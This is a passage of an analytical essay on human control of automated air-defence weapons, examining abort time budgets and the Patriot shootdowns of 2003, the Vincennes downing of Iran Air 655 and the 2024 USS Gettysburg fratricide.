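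Nearly all the delay in this case is the time a person takes to notice and react. If pressing the button accounts for half a second of the three-second delay, a button that worked instantly would prevent nine rounds from being fired. A physical block that keeps the barrels from pointing at the crew's own side would prevent all fire in that direction, without anyone having to react.

### Why a faster button may not help

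A better stop control shortens the time needed to send the stop command, t(send), and perhaps the time the command takes to work, t(effect). But if no sign of the error reaches the crew before the weapon hits, the time needed to sense the error, t(sense), is at least as long as the time until harm, T(harm), and the stop fails even if every other step takes no time.

In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports from the Navy's investigation that the sailors on watch did not know their identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working. An alarm might have alerted them to the failure, and could have done so well before any aircraft came back to land. A faster button for stopping the engagement could not have alerted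 them.

A clear sign that an engagement should stop does not guarantee a quick order to stop it. A voice on the radio asked the ship to stop shooting. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The speed of the button hardly matters with a delay that long, which is about fifteen times the interceptor's entire flight in the example above.

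### What a delay costs

The most direct way to allow more time to stop an engagement is to make the weapon wait before firing. A ten-second wait adds ten seconds to T(harm), but it also lets a real missile come closer. Boord and Hoffman calculate in *Missile Defense Problem* that a missile at the speed of sound travels 3.43 km during a ten-second reaction time. Ousborne notes that interceptions very close to the ship risk damage from debris.

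In this example, the same 280 m/s sea-skimmer approaches a ship armed with Sea Sparrows, which average 350 m/s and intercept best between 6.5 and 1.5 km, according to the National Research Council. To meet the missile at 6.5 km, the ship has to fire when the missile is 11.7 km away. The example assumes that the crew fires one interceptor at a time and needs two seconds after each miss to launch another, and that each interceptor has a 70% chance of a hit, which is an invented figure.

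| Delay before the first shot | First interception at | Possible attempts | Chance the missile gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 km | 3 | 3% |
| 10 seconds | 4.9 km | 2 | 9% |
| 20 seconds | 3.4 km | 2 | 9% |
| 30 seconds | 1.8 km | 1 | 30% |
| 40 seconds | None possible | 0 | 100% |

The risk to the ship rises in steps as the delay grows. The first ten seconds of delay triple the chance of a hit. The next ten don't reduce the number of interception attempts any further, although the interceptions happen closer to the ship. Someone choosing a delay for a real system would want to know where those steps fall, since a few extra seconds can add almost no risk at one point and a great deal at another.

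A missile first seen at 25 km takes 47 seconds to reach 11.7 km, and the crew can spend that time checking the track without losing any interception attempts. If the missile is first seen at 6 km, the crew has no such time, and even an immediate launch allows only two attempts. Better radar can therefore help protect friendly aircraft as well as the ship. Several missiles arriving together leave less time for checks, because a ship can guide only a limited number of interceptors at once and a delay on one target may delay the next.

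A delay also helps only if somebody uses it. When a false track gives no sign that anything is wrong, looking at it for ten more seconds will probably not save the aircraft, and the delay still leaves the ship with fewer attempts to stop a real target.

### Whether speed makes a veto pointless

People who want more automation and people who fear it often start from the same premise, that there may be too little time for human judgment. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, and expect its orbiting interceptors to face hundreds of launches within seconds, "with no time for a human decision on each shot". Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics of AI targeting warned a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that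 it may move faster than people can authenticate.

The time available to stop an engagement depends on the weapon. Nobody can veto the first second of a gun burst, but a crew engaging a ballistic missile may have two minutes, and a loitering munition may circle for two hours. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes an intermediate case, in which the operator may override the weapon's choice of target but has very little time to do so. It proposes setting guidelines for when the operator can override. These should shorten the time needed to decide, since the operator would no longer have to work out the rule during the engagement, but they would not shorten the time needed to notice a problem.

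The better reply to the speed argument is that people can make the decision earlier. This is an old idea in air defence. Ousborne wanted operators to manage weapons through "preestablished doctrine" rather than try to react in real time. *Meaningful human command* (2023) develops the idea into "advance control directives", which people use to authorise a system's actions beforehand. For instance, a captain might let a ship's gun fire automatically for twenty minutes, but only at objects approaching at missile speed inside a sector that friendly pilots have orders to avoid. These limits apply once the gun is on, without anyone having to notice anything.

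Limits on area and duration are stronger substitutes for a late veto than limits on target type, because a timer or a block on the gun's arc works even when the system has misclassified its target. A limit on target type depends on the classification that may be wrong, and a friendly jet can also fly at 280 m/s. Enabling automatic fire for twenty minutes a day instead of twenty-four hours cuts the time at risk by a factor of 72, but the risk falls by less if friendly aircraft tend to return during or just after an attack, when the gun is most likely to be on.

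Limits set in advance also cannot account for later changes in circumstances. If a damaged aircraft has to return through the forbidden sector, only someone who can still switch the gun off or hold its fire can protect it. This limitation matters less for a weapon active for one minute than for one active for hours, because less can change in a minute.

Somebody also has to decide when the limits loosen. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has described a system that can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant object that this leaves open who decides that the threat has accelerated, and which engagements the system must then refuse. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning in seconds with no human in the chain, because people wrote the rules beforehand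 and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. This shows how preparation can replace a late decision, but it is a weak guide to how much error to accept, because a false alarm sends people to a shelter for a while, whereas a false engagement can kill an aircrew.

### What people do with the time

An engineer can use a time budget to prove that there is too little time to stop an engagement, but not to prove that an operator will use the chance to stop one. Given two minutes to verify a track, an officer who trusts the system may approve the shot after ten seconds, while one who is unsure whom to call may use the full two minutes.

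Many aborts can arrive too late even when the average response time is shorter than the window. Suppose crews take 15 seconds on average to notice an error, decide and send an abort, and the window is 18 seconds. If their times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five seconds, more than a quarter of the aborts will arrive too late. Both the average and the spread have to come from observing real crews, preferably tired ones who have spent hours looking at tracks that were almost all correct.

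## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq offers rare evidence of how crews use the time they have. Within eleven days, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American fighter attacked a Patriot battery. British and American investigators published enough about the shootdowns to show what the crews saw and how they could have stopped the engagements. Much less has been published about the attack on the battery.

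Patriot's job in the war was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, says the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's emissions. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and the board counted eight successes and a probable ninth. In both shootdowns, the crews believed they were firing at a missile.

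### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They challenged it by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply and fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at almost 18,000 feet, just after the aircraft had begun its descent, and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

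This account comes from the RAF board of inquiry's findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American and British witnesses.

The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its descent matched the stored criteria. Those criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. One criterion was the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The crew's own IFF challenge therefore added little, because the computer already counted a missing reply as a sign of a missile, and a real missile would not have replied either.

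The Tornado did not answer because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the set before engine start and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the flight. Aircraft returning without IFF had a procedure to follow, but the crew didn't know that theirs had failed.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The poor communications may also explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.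 The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they may have made no difference on the night. If a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, Mode 1 would have failed too.

According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. It found that a delay would probably have been enough to stop the engagement, because the computer would likely have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could have waited without working out what the object was, finding the right officer or sending a command to a missile in flight, but they had been trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

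Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, gives a much shorter decision time of less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different things, such as the time from the symbol's first appearance and the time left after the crew had checked it. A crew with a minute could have tried calling headquarters over the relay, but ten seconds would have left it almost entirely dependent on limits set beforehand. The board's figure probably deserves more weight because it comes from an inquiry into this particular shot, whereas Hawley mentions the ten seconds in passing, in a discussion of ballistic missiles.

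It is also unclear which engagement mode the battery was in. The board's published findings describe the crew as launching the missile, which suggests that someone approved the shot, but Hawley attributes both shootdowns to reliance on automatic mode. Either way, the crew could have prevented the launch, by withholding approval or by vetoing it. They could also have aborted the missile in flight, but nothing on the screen gave them a reason to.

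American investigators reached a milder verdict than the British. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), they blamed the failed IFF and found no negligence, because the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed the rules among the causes. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame". The British finding is more useful for preventing a repeat, because a crew can obey a rule that lets them fire at whatever the computer labels a missile and still kill two of their own side.

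### The F-16

On 24 March an American F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of Najaf when a Patriot radar locked on to it. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar and hurt nobody, according to a Central Command statement that Fox News reported. The Defense Science Board adds that the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

It is unclear what the battery's crew saw, if anything. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that they had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the controls to veto a bad shot. This is weak evidence because it comes from a military news site rather than an inquiry, but the risk is real, since a crew under fire has good reasons to leave the console.

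It is also unclear how close the battery came to firing. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times for *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot "did the right thing", but a radar lock does not always lead to a launch. Another F-16 pilot, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, complained that Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis", and nearly all of those locks must have ended without a shot.

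The incident also gives a rough idea of what the crew that shot down the Tornado might have lost by waiting. If they had waited and the symbol had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have destroyed the radar and possibly killed people nearby. The troops behind them would then have had less protection from ballistic missiles until another radar took over. That is a serious loss, but usually a smaller one than a ballistic missile hitting a camp or a city, and a rule that requires crews to respond equally fast to both kinds of missile does not account for this difference.

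### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode and relied on keeping the launchers in standby to give them a "second look" before any shot. This arrangement failed on 2 April, when two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. A battery reported an incoming missile to the command centre that coordinated the batteries, and the centre accepted the identification. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile, which it judged to be heading for itself and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

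Two matching reports are strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each radar shows a false missile once in 100 opportunities. If the errors are independent, both radars will show one together once in 10,000. If a single cause produces the errors on both radars, they will show one together once in 100, and the second report adds no information. Hawley (2017) attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar, which could affect neighbouring batteries at once.

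The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so returning the launchers to ready let the system fire from the first available launcher. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush.

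Hawley led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, for which the staff read documents from the official inquiries. The wording of Central Command's summary also supports Hawley's version. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a 2004 news story copied on NBC News Clone, quotes the summary as stating that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that this violated proper procedures. The Washington Post describes the same summary as reporting an order to launch two missiles, but that is a paraphrase.

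Standby had therefore prevented firing until someone lifted it, but lifting it also removed the last human decision before firing. An order to make the launchers ready left the decision to fire with the operator in semi-automatic mode but let the battery fire on its own in automatic mode, and the director gave that order from another site. If putting the launchers on standby had also switched the battery to semi-automatic, the same order would have done what the director intended, though it would have added a step before firing at a real missile.

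The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that two missiles had launched and tried to evade them. The missiles destroyed his jet in less than ten seconds, according to White's father, who heard this from Navy officials. Only a hold-fire order could still have saved White. An Army board later decided that there had been enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley attributes the board's conclusion to hindsight bias. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

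Hawley seems to be right on the public evidence. The director had not meant to fire, so the launch was a sign that something had gone wrong. But an officer who believes a missile is coming has no obvious reason to call back the interceptors, even if they left early. To give the order in time, the director would have had to realise within a few seconds that the missile did not exist. The board had access to classified evidence, which may have shown a clearer warning.

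Sources also disagree about what the crews were looking at. Central Command says they mistook the jet's flight path for a missile's, and Hawley's own 2007 report likewise calls the aircraft misclassified. According to the 2017 account, there was no missile and the track was false. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted meeting point, searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18, which was "in the wrong place at the wrong time". Better software for telling aircraft from missiles might have saved White if Central Command is right. Under the later account, the crew could have known exactly where every friendly aircraft was and still had no reason to connect any of them with the false track, unless somebody thought to check what was flying near the interceptor's path. The Defense Science Board concedes that there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

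### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly". Exercises had shown the same weakness for years, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. It also found that air defence systems shared far less information than people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The batteries operated largely automatically, and crews were trained to trust the software. The board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, which had 9 ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition sorties.

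Those two numbers explain a good deal of the danger. If f is the chance that the system labels a friendly sortie as a missile, N is the number of sorties and M is the number of real missiles, all of which the system detects, then

share of apparent missiles that are friendly = fN / (fN + M)

The values of f below are invented, while the sorties and missiles are those of 2003.

| Chance of a false label | False missiles in 41,000 sorties | Real missiles | Friendly share |
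|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 sorties | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 sorties | About 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 sorties | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

Even a system that mislabeled only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile would have shown the crews about 4 false missiles beside 9 real ones, so nearly a third of the missiles on their screens would have been friendly aircraft. In a war with 900 missiles and the same number of sorties, the same system would have been wrong about one apparent missile in 200, and a crew that trusted it would nearly always have been right. Crews who learn to trust the software in drills full of incoming missiles are learning a habit that suits a war with 900 missiles but not the war of 2003.

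Crews still have reason to heed the label. A ballistic missile can kill far more people than a mistaken shot, so firing at all 13 targets would be better than firing at none. But crews often have some time to check. A check that caught three of the four false missiles without letting a real one through would cut the friendly share of the targets fired at from about a third to a tenth.

Hawley reports that 2 of the 11 Patriot engagements by American units (18%) were against friendly aircraft. That figure alarmed the Army, but with only 11 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The same two losses amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, with an interval from roughly one in 170,000 to one in 6,000. Neither rate can be applied to another war, because both depend on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky.

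The accident investigations also leave out the mistakes that crews caught. Nobody convenes a board of inquiry when an officer doubts a symbol and holds fire. If Patriot crews rightly withheld twenty shots that spring, their power to stop an engagement usually worked and the two shootdowns were exceptions, but if they withheld none, it failed every time. Investigators can trace how a wrong label led to a shot and identify the changes that would have prevented it, but because they start from accidents, their files do not show how often crews rightly held fire.

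### Undisciplined automation and trusting crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to make operators vigilant at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He wanted to know how air defence had reached a point where accidents like the two engagements were almost inevitable, and did not want another analysis of the engagements themselves. Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry files, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

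Hawley's answer starts with what the 2007 report calls "undisciplined automation" by the system's designers. They automated functions without enough thought for how this would affect operators, and expected operators to handle whatever the software could not. But they paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether a person could do them, or how to train someone for them. One of these tasks was catching wrong labels. Everyone assumed that operators would make up for the software's known mistakes, but nobody tested this.

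Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified its tracks, and in a March 2000 exercise it targeted friendly aircraft twice, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Hawley found that crew training and operating procedures did not reflect these problems. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 had also made the Army confident in the system's automatic mode.

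Hawley calls the later part of the chain misuse by the crews, specifically automation bias, which he attributes largely to how the Army prepared them. Training consisted mostly of drills with a correct sequence of steps, so a crew could become very good at the routine without learning to question a track. Personnel practices also put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. An Army board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley is reluctant to blame the operators, because they did what the Army had taught and rewarded.

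Hawley had written down most of this explanation in 1992, in a working paper on automation in air defence. That is the best reason to take it seriously, because an explanation this broad could probably fit almost any accident with an automated system. A warrant officer on the Army's investigating team later said that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley claims less, writing that specialists in the field are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very weak at predicting when or how many.

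Hawley's team recommended that the Army rethink the division of work between operators and software, so that soldiers would make the firing decisions in fact as well as in name, and that it train crews to a much higher level of expertise. The Defense Science Board independently made much the same recommendations, asking for new software and displays that would let operators understand and control an engagement as it ran, and for simulations with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". Leaving the surprises unbriefed is sensible because a crew that knows an exercise contains a friendly aircraft that looks hostile will look for one, and the crew in Kuwait had no such hint.

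### What changed afterwards

The quickest and most drastic change came after a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the particular shot. Commanders also barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art. A ballistic missile often arrives before a controller can answer, so Hawley thinks the Air Force's decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries launched nothing more during the invasion. The restriction did no harm only because, by luck, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, and it could do harm in a war where missile attacks continue.

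The senior British officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a ground or air controller after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure on the Tornado. These changes are modest, but they address the earliest failure. Aircrew who know that their IFF has failed can follow the procedure for returning without it, well before any battery crew has to decide whether to fire.

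The Army responded mainly with a new version of the Patriot software and a larger team at battalion headquarters that might take over firing decisions from the crew at the battery. The team resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis warship. Adding it amounted to admitting that "two people inside a van" could no longer run engagements by themselves. It was unclear whether the larger team could decide quickly enough, and the Army tried the arrangement in an operational test in 2006.

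Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, reports that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The unit had not reached its training goals beforehand, so the test is weak evidence about the software but better evidence about the training. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. According to Hawley, the request to release it mostly ignored these problems.

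By 2017 Hawley saw some real improvements. The Army had accepted that the system is not always right, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It had also added oversight of firing decisions. Instructors were using incidents like those of 2003 in training and teaching crews to query the system about its labels. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot shots.

Other things had barely changed. Training was not substantially longer, and soldiers still left the job before they became truly proficient. In tests of software upgrades, errors like those of 2003 still happened, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no count of these errors, so it is impossible to tell whether they had become rarer. Nearly all the public evidence about what changed comes from Hawley, who had argued for more reform than the Army carried out.

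Hawley is equally sceptical of what written rules had achieved. For roughly twenty years, systems such as Patriot had operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Officials and developers were confident that they met it, even when it meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". Both shootdowns would have met that standard, since people were at the controls throughout.

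### Suspected cases since then

Later cases are much harder to learn from. On 26 August 2024 a Ukrainian F-16 crashed during a Russian missile and drone attack, killing its pilot, Oleksii Mes. The Kyiv Independent described press reports that conflicted over whether the cause was a Patriot missile, mechanical failure or pilot error. Ukrinform's *CinC believes F-16 crash probe results to be delivered shortly* reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief promised to publish an official commission's findings and would not say in the meantime whether friendly fire was the cause.

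The EurAsian Times' *Patriot Missile Shot Down Ukraine's F-16 Fighter Jet* relays a later Wall Street Journal report. The Journal's sources suggested that a Patriot may have hit the jet because the batteries sent to Ukraine lacked Link 16, a network that gives units a shared picture of the airspace. If so, the case would closely resemble that of the isolated battery in Kuwait, but this explanation comes from press sources, not an inquiry.

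In March 2026, the US lost three F-15Es over Kuwait during its war with Iran, and all six aviators survived. Suspicion fell on a Kuwaiti fighter rather than a Patriot battery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, so these losses do not belong in Patriot's record.

A week later an explosion damaged homes in Bahrain. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair concluded with moderate to high confidence that an American-operated Patriot interceptor had passed over the neighbourhood, and that most of the damage came from the explosion. Bahrain's government replied that the missile had intercepted an Iranian drone in mid-air and saved lives. According to The Jerusalem Post, neither Bahrain nor Washington had provided evidence that a drone was there.

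## Shootdowns by Aegis warships

The US Navy's cruisers and destroyers carry Aegis, a system that combines a powerful radar, computers and several kinds of missile. Officers and sailors run it from the combat information centre, a room of consoles and large screens. More people see each track there than in a Patriot control van, so more people can doubt it.

Aegis cruisers have shot down aircraft by mistake. USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing 290 people, and USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. Officers ordered both shots, so human authority over firing was not enough to prevent the mistake in either case.

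### Modes, written rules and the firing key

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) find that Aegis and Patriot work in very similar ways in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An Aegis crew can identify and engage targets by hand or switch on what the Navy calls doctrines, which are rules entered into the computer beforehand.

| Setting | What the computer does | What people do |
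|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Follows the track | Label it friendly, unknown or hostile |
| IFF and identification doctrines | Challenges aircraft in a chosen area, and labels tracks by position, speed, course and reply | Watch the labels, and can still identify tracks themselves |
| Drop-Track doctrine | Removes tracks that fit the criteria for false ones, such as weather clutter | Choose the criteria |
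| Auto SM | Picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew | Order the shot |
| Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet set conditions | Can halt the engagement |

A captain might, for example, write a rule that covers anything approaching from the east below 50 metres, at more than 250 m/s and without a friendly IFF reply. With that rule active under Auto-Special, the captain has in effect approved every such shot in advance, and the crew can only veto individual shots. This gives a commander finer control than Patriot's mostly all-or-none automatic mode. Drop-Track has a less obvious risk. If the criteria are wrong, the computer takes a real object off the screen and nobody can question the removal.

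Aegis warships have a physical control called the fire-inhibit switch. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who watched Aegis crews train, describes it in *Army of None* (2018) as a hardware cut-off. No missile can launch, whatever command the computer sends, unless someone has inserted a key and turned it to the firing position. The switch is therefore very dependable, but only if the crew chooses to prevent a launch. A captain who expects an attack has to leave the key in the firing position, and turning it back cannot recall a missile that has already launched.

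Aegis also has an automatic stop that relies on IFF. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the system challenges every target before a missile shot. If the target replies correctly in Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF that only friendly forces can answer, the system will not let the ship fire. The crew doesn't have to notice the reply for this to work, but the reply has to reach the part of the computer that controls the launch.

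### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles at it, believing it to be an F-14 fighter.

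Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation and had the ship's data tapes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that his findings contradicted the Pentagon's first public account. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said the aircraft was outside its normal air corridor, flying at more than 500 mph and diving. Fogarty found that it had stayed in the corridor, flying at between 400 and 475 mph, and was climbing.

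The tapes also contradicted the crew about the airliner's identity. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the airliner transmitted one code throughout in Mode III, the form of IFF that civilian aircraft use. Sailors on the Vincennes reported a reply in Mode II, which is purely military, on a code they associated with Iranian F-14s. Military aircraft also use Mode III, so a correct report would not have proved that the aircraft was civilian, but the false Mode II report was a strong reason to think it was military.

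Fogarty thought the false reply probably came from the airfield. An operator had pointed the IFF query at Bandar Abbas when the airliner took off and did not move it as the airliner flew away, so a military aircraft on the ground may have sent the reply. The equipment would then have reported the reply correctly, and the operator would have attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

The mistake about altitude is harder to explain, because the computer had the right figures throughout. The large screens that the captain watched did not show altitude. Sailors had to read it from small numerical displays that gave no rate of climb, so they had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Vincennes crew had to do this during a gun battle, while the ship turned hard enough to throw loose equipment around the room. Crowe recommended improving the displays.

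The captain also had much less than seven minutes. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* describes one team in the command centre working frantically for 3 minutes and 45 seconds against the gunboats. Rogers was responsible for that fight too, and he relied on others to tell him what the aircraft was doing. The ship sent radio warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that an airliner could not have heard, and the crew took the silence as a further bad sign.

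The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe defending Rogers, who he said "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to establish that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. Rogers believed that he might lose his ship if he waited, so without that evidence he fired. Requiring approval usually has the opposite effect, because a commander who is in doubt holds fire.

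Every control worked as its designers intended. Rogers had the authority to hold fire, and the missiles could not launch until he turned the firing key, which he did some seconds beforehand. Kahn and colleagues cite an analysis that found Aegis had worked correctly. In terms of the four conditions for a working stop, the people who had to notice the error did not, although the ship's sensors had collected the necessary information and there was time to act.

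### Arguments about why the crew misread the screen

Fogarty's report pointed to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data. According to the report, once sailors had heard that the aircraft was an F-14, they interpreted later information to fit an attack. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. The Navy then set up a research programme on decisions under stress. According to Kahn and colleagues, this research added two further causes, the design of the Aegis display and the way earlier events had framed the situation for the crew.

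Later analysts have suggested a simpler cause for the altitude error. The Vincennes and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had each given the airliner a track number, and the system merged the two records under the Sides's number. The Vincennes's old number was then reassigned to a distant American aircraft that was descending. A sailor who typed in the old number would have seen a falling altitude and mistakenly reported it as the airliner's.

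The two explanations call for different remedies. If expectation distorted what sailors saw, the Navy should train them to look for evidence against their first impression. If they read accurate figures for the wrong aircraft, it should stop reusing track numbers during an engagement. The tapes cannot show which explanation is correct, because they recorded the computer's data but not what each sailor was looking at or thinking. Both could be true, since a sailor who expected a dive would have had little reason to check the track number.

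Investigators faulted one officer for not adequately verifying the information he passed to Rogers, but the Pentagon punished nobody. In a letter that opens the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the Secretary of Defense approved the findings and withdrew an administrative censure that a lower commander had reported.

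### USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, was in charge of air and missile defence for the group of ships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a summary of the Navy's investigation, attributes the shootdown to too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and if necessary insisting, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake.

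The Gettysburg and the rest of the group had little practice working together. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of supply ships had also cut a joint exercise before the deployment from ten days to two. The Gettysburg took no part in planning that night's strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's reading of the redacted report, states that the crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the fighters defending the group.

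Equipment failures then removed most of the crew's means of recognising a friendly aircraft. Link 16, the data link that shares aircraft positions, was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 IFF failures a day during the week before. There were five in the last five hours, about twice that rate. The crew reset the equipment each time but did not report the failures to the group, although standing orders required working IFF.

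Several further problems coincided shortly before midnight UTC. A new watch was taking over in the combat information centre, and the crew had reduced the radar's coverage to protect the cruiser's helicopter as it came in to land. The radar on the group's airborne early-warning plane was also faulty. Marine Corps Times reports that people on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the system had tagged two returning jets as "unknown".

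By Shukla's chronology, the ship detected two incoming tracks at 23:23, and within about a minute it announced by radio that it was engaging and fired an SM-2 missile. The target was an F/A-18 already in contact with the carrier's approach controllers. It was flying at 300 knots (about 154 m/s), roughly half the speed of a typical anti-ship cruise missile, and at 2,000 feet, much higher than a missile that skims the waves. Its speed and altitude were a reason to doubt the label, though they did not exclude every threat, since Houthi drones fly even slower. The two aviators ejected just before the missile hit. The ship fired a second SM-2 at the next jet about 40 seconds after the first.

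### Why IFF did not block the launch

If Eyer is right about the automatic stop, the computer should have blocked firing at either jet. He attributes the failure to undisclosed faults in the IFF software, which caused some messages to get stuck before they reached the people and functions that needed them. He also says two sailors had identified the jet correctly. One received a good Mode 5 reply, but the ship lost the track while the helicopter was landing and mislabelled the jet as a missile when it reappeared. The other recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but that report also got stuck.

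Eyer wrote in early 2025, before the Navy published anything, and relied on unnamed sources. Navy officials have since supported part of his account, telling TWZ that the IFF fault was a software problem that also affected other ships and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The story of the two sailors is less certain.

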